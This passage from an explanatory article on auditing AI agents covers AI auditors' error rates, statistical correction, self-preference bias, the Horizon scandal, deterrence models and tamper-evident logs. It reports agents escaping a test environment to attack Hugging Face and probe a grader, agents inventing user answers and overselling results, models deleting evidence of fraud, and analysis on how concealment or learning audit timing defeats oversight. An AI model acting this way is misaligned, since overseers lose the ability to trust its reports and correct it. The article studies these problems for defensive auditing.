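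Even in the top row, the AI auditor makes each hour of reviewers' work 16 times as productive. Six full-time reviewers could read all 250 alarms a day and would find about 146 of the year's roughly 180 severe decisions. If they read 250 randomly chosen files a day instead, they would find about 9. The difficulty is keeping them attentive, since each reviewer would read 42 alarms a day and see a real one about every 15 working days. The people who approved coding agents' requests were already missing most dangerous commands after 50 requests.

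MALT also has too few harmless transcripts to show whether an auditor belongs in the lower rows. If an auditor raised no alarms on any of the 1,014, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 15 false alarms a day. To establish a rate below 0.01%, the auditor would have to raise no alarms on about 30,000 of the insurer's own harmless decisions, and people would have to confirm that those decisions were harmless.

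Some companies do run monitors that raise very few alarms. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 conversations to people for moderately severe alerts. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, or fewer than one every two days at the insurer's volume. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. But a low alert count could mean either that the monitor is accurate or that it misses all but the most blatant cases.

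### When alarms outnumber reviewers

If the insurer has only two people to read alarms, and each alarm takes ten minutes, they can read 84 a day. The other 166 join a backlog that reaches about 5,000 within a month. If the two reviewers pick alarms at random, they read a third of them, so they find only 27% of severe decisions even though the auditor flags 80%.

A less sensitive auditor could do better. Suppose it flags only 60% of severe decisions but has a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises about 50 alarms a day, few enough for the two reviewers to read them all, so the insurer finds 60% of its severe decisions, more than twice as many as before.

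*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators. In its mathematical model, a regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because penalties are limited, the firm can end up complying fully, causing harm until the regulator recognises it, or redesigning its conduct endlessly.

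More monitoring can end the cycle of redesign, but only if the regulator invests above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator finds more violations and has more work, but total harm may not fall. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. When people have too little time to review everything the AI flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

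This is theory about firms that adapt on purpose. An AI insurance agent that misreads a clause isn't trying to avoid the auditor. The closest parallel is probably a vendor that patches each fault the insurer reports and introduces a slightly different one in the next version. But the point about limited human time doesn't depend on motive.

### Correcting the AI's count

An insurer that only wants to know how common an error is doesn't need to read every alarm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, used AI judges in this way on 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The judges looked for agents that oversold their success, such as by declaring an incomplete task finished, and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In a public dataset, they found severe overselling in 1.8% of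 sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

False alarms can badly distort rates this low. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, those errors would make up more than half of a reported 1.9% rate. Zhang therefore had people review and rewrite the judges' instructions, paying particular attention to false positives in severe cases. This seems to have worked, since rates were near zero in Transluce's own sessions, though those sessions may have been easier to judge.

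Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, measures the distortion in the AI auditor's error rate and subtracts it. Suppose the AI auditor reads all 150,000 decisions in a 30-day month and flags 6% as wrong. Human reviewers check a random 1,800 of them, the usual 60 a day. In that sample, the AI flags 108 decisions and the reviewers find 36 errors. The AI overstated the error rate by 72 in 1,800, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the month is 6% − 4% = 2%.

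If 1 stands for "wrong" and 0 for "right", the method is

estimate = AI's rate over all decisions − average of (AI's verdict − human's verdict) in the sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased, or right on average, however often the AI auditor errs. The sample has to come from all decisions, not just the flagged ones, because otherwise the calculation would leave out the errors that the auditor missed.

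The human sample alone also gives 2% in this example, and the AI can only make that estimate more precise. If the AI had flagged 7% of the sample but 6% of the whole month, the sample probably contained more errors than average, and the method would lower the estimate to allow for that.

Whether precision improves depends on how often the AI and the reviewers disagree. The human sample alone has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. If the AI catches every real error but also wrongly flags 4% of decisions, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 0.9 points, which is worse than using the human sample alone. If the AI wrongly flags only 0.5% of decisions, the margin falls to about 0.3 points. Without the AI, reviewers would have to read nearly four times as many files to match that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction also beats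 human review alone only within certain ranges of AI accuracy.

The insurer can also give a mediocre AI less influence:

estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (AI's rate overall − AI's rate in the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the formula above, and setting w = 0 leaves the AI out. In the 6% example, the best weight is about one third, which reduces the margin to roughly 0.5 points.

The method is much less useful for severe decisions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few human-labelled examples, and sets its own minimum at 15. The insurer has 1,800 labels a month, but they include only 0.18 severe decisions on average. If the AI flagged 5% of decisions as severe and the reviewers found none, the estimate would be about zero with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point,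 a hundred times the true rate. Hall and Thompson's advice to use AI auditors to estimate prevalence therefore suits the insurer's ordinary errors, which affect 2% of decisions, but is little help with severe ones, which occur once in 10,000.

The correction also relies on the human verdicts being right. If reviewers can't tell that a report in the file describes a different house, the corrected estimate leaves out that error too.

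### An audit of 1,300 transcripts

The most ambitious audit so far to rely on AI readers examined an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and described their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

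The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a transcript of just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. If every transcript were that length, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

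The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed layers of further agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of model credits, or about $300 per transcript. An insurance claim leaves a far shorter record, so auditing one should cost much less. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR accepted no payment but received the credits for free, so the investigation depended on OpenAI for its computing as well as its evidence.

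Reading the AI's output then became a problem of its own. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. METR gives three reasons to be cautious about the results:

- The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and others probably remain. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
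- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One transcript showed an agent submitting a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocuous description. The analysis agent didn't clearly explain that this was deceptive. A second one thought the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents in the attack had approved the change.
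- The investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents were lying. They noticed no specific case but were not confident that they would have detected one.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which AI auditors were similarly lenient in borderline cases. They often spotted a gap in the evidence immediately, then drifted towards qualified agreement after the audited AI explained itself.

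METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But it also says that a comparable investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. For the same reason, companies will probably keep using AI auditors despite their errors. METR's analysts had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents were trying to do. The insurer has an easier task, because it can ask narrow questions, such as whether the cause of damage given in a refusal matches the one in the customer's letter, and a person can check the answer in a minute.

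An AI auditor that reads every record still sees only the records it receives. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and those dates excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. An AI auditor also can't reliably tell from a record alone whether someone has altered it.

### Do models favour their own family?

GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the models under investigation, and its agents made up about 5% of those in the attack. Even an honest auditor may rate work by related models too generously, a tendency known as self-preference. Hall and Thompson left this question for later work, but other researchers have measured self-preference in several settings.

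Complaint handling is the setting closest to insurance. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four AI judges rate customer-service agents, and each judge favoured its own model family most, with GPT-5 showing the weakest preference. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude judge with a GPT judge. The Claude judge gave higher ratings in general and rated Claude agents a further 0.75 points higher on a 7-point scale, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. An insurer that uses an AI auditor to compare two agents may therefore rank them correctly, but one that sets a pass mark of 5 could let through work that deserves 4.3.

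An AI judge's apparent preference for its own company's models may be partly justified, because those models may be better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) allowed for this by comparing judges with human ratings and with unrelated judges, and still found self-preference in most pairs of related models. *M-GATE* (2026), which studied translation, controlled for quality and found self-preference mainly in Google's judge. The effect was negligible or not statistically significant in the Anthropic and OpenAI judges.

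*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so they may have had no bias towards their own text. But they all strongly favoured AI writing. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

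If that preference extends to claim files, an AI auditor from another company may also rate the agent's fluent explanation of a refusal as more convincing than the customer's clumsy letter. Comparing AI judges with one another wouldn't reveal this bias. *M-GATE* acknowledges that its method can't detect a bias all its judges share.

Models also tend to be more lenient when they review an action in the same conversation where they took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just acted. In a new conversation, a model rated working code above faulty code 99% of the time. When it rated its own code in the same response that contained the code, the figure dropped to 89%. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious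 instructions planted in the material they were given. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself.

The insurer should therefore run its AI auditor in a new session, not the one where the agent settled the claim. It should also test the auditor on the agent's own past decisions, because Khullar and colleagues found the bias much weaker, or absent, when models rated work by people or other models. The insurer can then use a human-checked sample to correct the overall error rate for any remaining favouritism, but the sample won't identify the individual customers whose wrongful refusals the auditor let pass.

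## What goes wrong when an audit relies on the agent's own account?

Every check described so far depends on written records of what the agent did, whether the checker is a supervisor with 60 sampled files, a second approver, an outside auditor or an AI that goes through all 5,000 claims a day. At the insurer, the agent and its harness wrote most of those records.

Suppose the agent refuses the claim for the burned house and enters "policy lapsed in March" as the reason, although the customer had paid on time. As with the misfiled investigator's report, anyone who has only the claim file sees a refusal that follows the rules. Adding reviewers or reading more files doesn't help.

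### The Horizon records

A well-known case of this kind involved Horizon, a computer system without AI that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's Post Office. From 1999, subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run Post Office branches, kept their accounts on it. Horizon calculated from recorded transactions how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the difference appeared as a shortfall. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a faulty computer system.

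A shortfall is calculated by subtraction, so an error in the recorded transactions can create one when no money is missing. For example, if the software counts a £2,000 cash delivery twice, the branch looks £2,000 short. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon had produced false shortfalls many times. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that the convictions rested on false evidence.

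The High Court also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. From inside the branch, a subpostmaster could not tell whether an entry had been wrong from the start or somebody had changed it later. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, relied on records kept by its supplier.

Keeping the accounts is also not much use if nobody has kept the software that produced them. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the campaigner Lord Beamish described an older system, Capture, as a faulty program that depended on floppy disks, some of them corrupted. He said that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information about Capture, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked. At the time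 of the debate, the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The insurer could lack the same kind of information if its vendor retires a model and a customer disputes one of that model's refusals three years later.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English law made Horizon's records hard to dispute. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. One complaint was that prosecutions could fail merely because the evidence missed these technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section, and the Law Gazette comments that the Post Office "got its way".

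Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant only has to show that the software *may* have malfunctioned, and the other side must then prove that it worked. But subpostmasters had little more than a screen and an unexplained shortfall, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the program and the fault reports. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system.

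Attempts to change the rule in 2026 have achieved little so far. In February, a group of peers proposed bringing back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that it is extremely difficult for a defendant to prove that a computer is not working. But she feared that such a broad rule could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would also cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.

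In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a softer version that would have removed the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter of the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed to him to prefer acting through court rules. According to Parallel Parliament, he also cited a letter from the minister about stricter requirements abroad. In France, for example, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols. He said criminal justice in such countries continued to function.

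The court rules have moved slowly as well. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft changes on hearsay and direct evidence from computers, which ministers were to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, dated 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The drafts concern how courts handle the evidence, so the presumption itself would remain even if they became law.

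An auditor who accepts an agent's log unless somebody can point to a fault makes the same presumption. The customer with the burned house is in much the same position as the subpostmaster, since the insurer holds the log, the instructions and the list of model versions. The minister's objection applies here too, because the insurer can't prove that everything worked for each of 5,000 claims a day. Her narrower idea suits the insurer better. The insurer could require independent evidence whenever a serious refusal rests solely or mainly on the agent's record.

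Auditors can also use a distinction that the Ministry of Justice proposed. The ministry would have limited any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and excluded material that a device captures, such as a text message or a photograph. In a claim file, the customer's letter and the photographs of the damage are captured, while the agent's summary of the letter and its reason for refusing the claim are generated. The letter is better evidence of what the customer wrote than the summary is, though a reviewer short of time might prefer the summary.

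### What agents report about their own work

An agent writes fluent descriptions of its own conduct, and these can be wrong even when the harness has recorded every tool call correctly. Horizon also made errors, but they were in its sums, and it did not describe its own conduct.

Zhang's study of 8,600 real coding sessions found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public ones. A session counted as overselling if a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better tested than the transcript supported. For example, an agent might say that all tests had passed when it had never run them, or leave an error out of its summary. A case was severe only if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, and honest misreadings did not qualify.

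In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply all sixteen times. The agent made up specific answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted inventing them. An auditor who had only the saved file would have seen what looked like a well-documented consultation, but the transcript also contained the empty replies, which showed that the answers were invented.

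The 1.8% therefore covers only overselling that the rest of the transcript contradicts or fails to support. If an agent misreports an event that its harness never recorded, a judge reading the transcript may have nothing to compare the report with. The rate also doesn't transfer directly to insurance. It would mean 90 files a day at the insurer, but the rate was far lower in the research team's own coding sessions.

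Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. At the insurer, an agent that couldn't open the fire investigator's report might decide the claim without it and write a summary in which every sentence was true. A reviewer would notice the omission only if they knew the report existed.

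Models can also delete evidence when someone in authority tells them to. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a simulation in which a chief executive asked 16 models to delete messages about fraud and violence. Twelve models deleted them in at least some of their ten runs, and the other four never did.

The auditor doesn't need to decide whether an agent meant to mislead anyone. In Khurdi's tests, a database comparison exposed Llama 3.3 70B's false refusals, and it would have exposed them equally well if they had been innocent mistakes.

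### Why a stated reason is not proof of the cause

When the insurer's agent refuses a claim, it adds a reason, such as "damage due to gradual wear". The model writes this reason as it writes any other text, by choosing words that fit what came before, so the stated reason may not be what led to the refusal.

Asking the agent later is even less reliable. If an auditor asks in December why the agent refused a claim in June, the model usually has no memory of the decision beyond what is in the file. Its explanation may be sensible, but it is inferred from the file, as an outsider's would be, rather than remembered.

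For a single customer, this may not matter much. The auditor can read the policy and the plumber's report and decide whether gradual wear justified the refusal, whatever the agent's real reason was. The real reason matters more when the auditor wants to predict how the agent will handle other claims, or suspects that it is using information it shouldn't. Suppose the agent refuses water claims from one district unusually often, citing gradual wear each time. Old pipes nearly always have some wear, so an auditor reading the reasons one by one would find each acceptable and would not discover that the customer's postcode had made the difference.

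An experiment can show what influenced the agent's decisions. The auditor runs one of these claims through the agent 50 times and gets 45 refusals, then changes only the postcode and gets 12 refusals in 50 more runs. The postcode evidently has a large effect, although the agent never mentioned it. The auditor can test the stated reason in the same way, by deleting the plumber's remark about wear. If the agent still refuses 44 times out of 50, the remark had little influence.

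This test has limits. If the postcode and the remark are each enough to produce a refusal, deleting only one changes nothing, and neither will seem to matter until the auditor removes both together. The test also measures what the agent tends to do, which may differ from what it did on one day in June. And it needs the exact file, instructions and model version from June, so the auditor again depends on someone having recorded them.

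Stated reasons are still worth keeping, because they can count against the agent. A recorded plan to close a file without checking it, for example, is good reason for suspicion and gives the auditor something specific to look for. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence, because an agent that had gone wrong could have written the same words.

### When rare audits deter misconduct

The errors described so far in the agent's account had nothing to do with the audit, but an agent that expects an audit may also change what it does and what it leaves behind. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model.

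The economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 that a rational person will not break a rule if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain. Large penalties can therefore make up for rare checks. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 10 points, the penalty is 1,000 points, and an audit always detects the violation. Auditing just over 1% of cases is then enough, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. The insurer's 60 reviews a day already cover 1.2% of its claims. By this reasoning, a sample could prevent deliberate violations even if it finds almost none of the severe decisions.

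Concealment changes the sum. In the model, an agent that breaks the rule can also spend something to make the violation harder to find. For each option, the calculation is

audit rate needed = (gain − cost of concealing) / (chance that an audit finds the violation × sanction)

and the auditor has to meet the highest rate that any option requires. With invented numbers and a sanction of 1,000:

| Spent on concealment | Net gain | Chance that an audit finds the violation | Audit rate needed |
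|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 8 | 5% | 16% |
| 6 | 4 | 0% | No rate is enough |

If the agent can choose only between the first two rows, the insurer must audit 16% of its claims, or 800 a day. It could instead raise the sanction to 16,000 and go back to auditing 1%. Neither remedy works in the last row, because an audit that finds nothing never leads to a sanction. Gans and Holden prove more generally that when an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains, no audit rate or sanction will deter every type of agent.

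They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, as in the first two rows. The agent must be unable to learn before it acts whether its case will be audited. The sanction must be scalable, so that an agent can lose more than the reward for the task.

Advance knowledge does so much damage because it lets the agent avoid the sanction by never breaking the rule in a case that will be audited. Suppose the agent can pay 3 to find out whether a claim is due for audit, and gains 10 each time it breaks the rule. With an audit rate of a, it pays 3 on every claim and gains 10 on a share 1 − a of them. This is profitable unless a is at least 70%, however large the sanction is. Gans and Holden point out that rare but severe audits, which look economical, are also the most exposed to this problem.

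Scalable sanctions matter most when the agent has no legitimate way to succeed. If stopping earns nothing and an agent caught cheating loses only the reward it was trying to win, cheating can't leave it worse off than stopping, unless the attempt itself has some other downside. An insurer would create this situation by scoring its agent only on closed claims. An agent missing a document it needed would score zero for waiting and might score something for closing the claim anyway.

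Giving the agent credit for stopping reduces this incentive. If it earns 4 points for referring a claim it can't settle, then spending 6 to gain 10 nets the same 4 points as a referral. The audit rate needed in the second row also falls by half, to 8%. Credit for stopping is one of the few measures that help even when the agent can erase the evidence.

Gans and Holden apply the conditions to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answer strings they found. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they kept attacking other systems to learn about that check and defeat it. OpenAI's grader did not perform one. Most of the tasks the agents discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so an honest agent would probably have earned nothing.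 The worst penalty the agents anticipated was disqualification, which could not deter those that thought they were already disqualified.

The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. Gans and Holden attribute the failure to the size of the sanction and the timing of the draw, both of which OpenAI chose. The timing mattered because a grader fixed in advance was worth investigating. Their explanation is persuasive, but they fitted it to a single case after the fact.

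### How more auditing can catch a smaller share

More auditing can make the remaining violations harder to catch. Suppose an agent gains 100 from a violation and faces a sanction of 200 if caught. An audit always finds an unconcealed violation, but spending 20 on concealment cuts the chance that an audit finds it to 20%. The agent's gain is too large for these audits to deter the violation.

If the insurer audits 8% of cases, the expected penalty without concealment is 16. Concealment alone would cost the agent 20, so it doesn't conceal, and the insurer catches 8% of its violations. If the insurer raises the audit rate to 20%, the expected penalty without concealment rises to 40. Concealment would cost the agent 20 plus an expected penalty of 8, or 28 in total, so it now conceals. Audits detect only 20% of the concealed violations they examine, so the insurer catches 4% of all violations,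 half the earlier share, despite doing two and a half times as many audits.

The extra audits may still be worthwhile, because they deter agents that have less to gain. Suppose there are 1,000 opportunities to gain 100 from a violation and 1,000 to gain 20:

| Audit rate | Violations | Violations caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

Violations fall by half, but the number caught falls by three quarters. A manager who judged the programme by the number caught would greatly overestimate how well it had worked. Each remaining violation may also do more damage, because in the model concealment can itself harm third parties.

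Whether the catch rate falls depends on how much concealment lowers the chance of discovery, relative to what the agent gives up to conceal. If concealment in this example cut that chance to 60% instead of 20%, the agent would still not conceal at an audit rate of 20%, and the insurer would catch 20% of its violations. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of this tradeoff for AI agents.

### Does a trained agent respond to sanctions?

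All of this assumes that the agent understands the rules and chooses whatever earns it the most. It's not obvious that a language model does this, or how a sanction of 1,000 points would affect its choices.

During training, the developer can sanction misbehaviour by lowering the model's score for that run, which makes such behaviour less likely. The developer can make this penalty as large as it likes, whereas a court can't collect more money than a person has. But the insurer's agent has usually finished its training. If a reviewer then finds a violation, subtracting points has no effect unless somebody uses the result to train the agent again. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its options. They also note that the agent may give up nothing by concealing a violation if it uses the provider's computers to do it, which would make the problem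 worse than in the table.

Very rare sanctions may also teach a model very little. An agent that reads about an audit policy, and believes what it reads, could take a 1% risk into account from the first day, but an agent that learns only from its scores has to experience the penalty. If it misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 training runs and the developer audits 1% of runs, it is penalised about once in a million runs, and 99 out of 100 violations keep their reward. In Becker's formula, a small chance of a large penalty is equivalent to a large chance of a small one, but this may well not hold in training. If the audits miss concealed violations, training could favour agents that conceal well.

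The July incident nevertheless suggests that incentives matter to some agents. The agents changed their behaviour because they expected a check that did not exist, but much of the change consisted of attempts to hide what they had done. They were working on tests of hacking ability, which required them to look for ways around barriers, so an agent that settles windscreen claims might react differently.

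The threat of sanctions will not prevent most of the insurer's errors. An agent that mistakes a burst pipe for a flood gains nothing from the mistake and has no reason to hide it. The insurer has to find such mistakes by ordinary sampling, and will catch only as many as that sampling detects.

Becker's reasoning fits the people around the agent better than the agent itself. A vendor that earns a fee for every automatically settled claim has a reason to overlook doubtful ones, and it can understand a penalty clause in a contract. But the size of the penalty is still limited, because a vendor can't pay more than its assets and won't sign a contract that might ruin it.

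The condition about evidence applies whatever the agent's motives, because if the agent can change or omit the only record of a decision, the auditor may miss an honest mistake as easily as a violation. The insurer can save the customer's letter and the investigator's report in their original form, somewhere the agent can read but not write. It can also draw its 60 files after the day's claims have closed, using a program the agent has no access to, so the agent can't find out in advance which files will be checked. Cryptography can protect the log from later changes, and a separate system can keep its own record of the payments. If the agent wrote "policy lapsed in March" by mistake, though, neither measure would correct the entry, and somebody would have to look up the payment.

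## How do tamper-evident logs work, and what do they leave unproved?

Suppose an insurer's AI agent refuses a claim for a burned house and logs the reason "policy lapsed in March". The family then produces bank statements showing it had paid its premiums, and somebody at the insurer changes the logged reason to "suspected arson". In an ordinary database, that change takes one command and may leave no trace. A tamper-evident log lets others detect the edit later, though it doesn't prevent it.

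### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

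In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, followed by entry i)

Here are three of the insurer's decisions, with invented hashes shortened to six characters:

| Entry | Decision | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windscreen, paid €450 | 000000 | a41f7c |
| 2 | House fire, refused, "policy lapsed in March" | a41f7c | 5e09d2 |
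| 3 | Travel, paid €90 | 5e09d2 | c7b318 |

If somebody changes the reason in entry 2, the entry's hash changes too, say to 18d6f4. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 5e09d2, so a program that recalculates the hashes finds a mismatch. Deleting entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, also causes a mismatch.

### The owner can rewrite the whole chain

The mismatch appears only if the person who edited entry 2 stopped there. The insurer controls the log, so it can also put 18d6f4 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash, which becomes, say, 9b27e0. The new chain passes every check. An ordinary computer could do the same for a year's 1.8 million entries in seconds or minutes.

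Digital signatures solve part of the problem. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the harness signs every entry, an intruder who gets into the database without the key can't forge one. But the insurer has the key, so it can rewrite entries and sign them again.

Someone else can detect the rewriting if they hold a copy of the latest hash from before the change. A checkpoint is a summary of the log at one moment, signed by the log's owner, that typically gives the number of entries, the latest hash and the time. Suppose the insurer sent its auditor the checkpoint "3 entries, c7b318" on the evening of the refusal. The rewritten chain ends in 9b27e0, so it doesn't match. The insurer can't easily claim that the auditor invented the checkpoint, because the insurer signed it. The auditor stores only a few hundred bytes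 and learns nothing about any customer.

A mismatch shows that something in the first three entries has changed, but not which entry or what it said before. Recovering the original reason requires a copy of the entry. Entries added since the last checkpoint are also unprotected. If the insurer sends a checkpoint each midnight, it can rewrite up to 5,000 decisions before anyone has a checkpoint that would reveal the change. With hourly checkpoints, the number falls to about 200.

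### Finding one entry among 1.8 million

Suppose the family wants to confirm that its refusal letter matches the log that the auditor's checkpoint covers. With a hash chain, the family would have to recalculate every link from its entry to the checkpoint. Even if the insurer replaced the other customers' entries with their hashes, a year's worth of hashes would come to about 58 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. If four decisions have the hashes A, B, C and D, a program hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D together to get CD, and then AB and CD together to get the root, ABCD. The root depends on all four decisions, and the insurer puts it in the checkpoint.

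If the family's refusal is the second decision, the insurer gives the family two hashes, A and CD. The family hashes its own entry to get B, combines A and B to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. If they match, the entry was in the log. The two supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they don't reveal the other three decisions.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a day's 5,000 entries, the proof has up to 13 hashes. For a year's 1,825,000 entries, it has about 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, and for the 26 million decisions that Ramp counted in a month, it would have 25.

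A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If the insurer adds two decisions, E and F, the new root is the hash of ABCD and EF together. An auditor who already holds ABCD needs only EF to confirm that the insurer has added to the old log without altering it. Most proofs need more hashes than this one, but for a log of 1.8 million entries they never need more than about 22. An auditor can therefore check every day that the insurer hasn't rewritten anything, without downloading the log.

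### From seized computers to web certificates

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) traces hash-chained audit logs back at least to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. Their design was meant to protect logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. After every entry, the computer replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the computer finds only the current key and can't use it to recover earlier keys and forge past entries, but can write anything in new ones. In 2009, Ma and Tsudik named another weakness, the truncation attack, in which someone deletes the newest entries and leaves a shorter chain with no broken links.

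Also in 2009, Crosby and Wallach introduced the history tree, a tree of hashes that allows short proofs that an entry belongs to a log and that a later log extends an earlier one. Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, applied such proofs to the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Its logs are public, so a website's owner can look for certificates that somebody else obtained for the site. When a certificate authority submits a new certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it within a stated time. If the certificate is not in the log by then, the signed promise is evidence of the failure.

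An insurer could do something similar by sending a signed receipt with every refusal letter. A customer could later demand an inclusion proof for the entry in the receipt, and if the insurer couldn't provide one, it would have to explain why. *Agent Record* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, an internet standards body, would apply Certificate Transparency to agents' event logs.

A log's owner can still show different logs to different people. The insurer might show its regulator a log that records the house fire as "suspected arson" and show the family one that records the policy as lapsed. If it maintained both versions, each would have its own valid checkpoints, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so the regulator and the family could each check everything they received and find nothing wrong.

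They would discover the deception by comparing checkpoints. If the insurer has signed two checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots, that proves it kept two histories. Somebody has to make the comparison, either by exchanging checkpoints directly or by relying on a place where everyone sees the same checkpoint.

### Checkpoints on a public ledger

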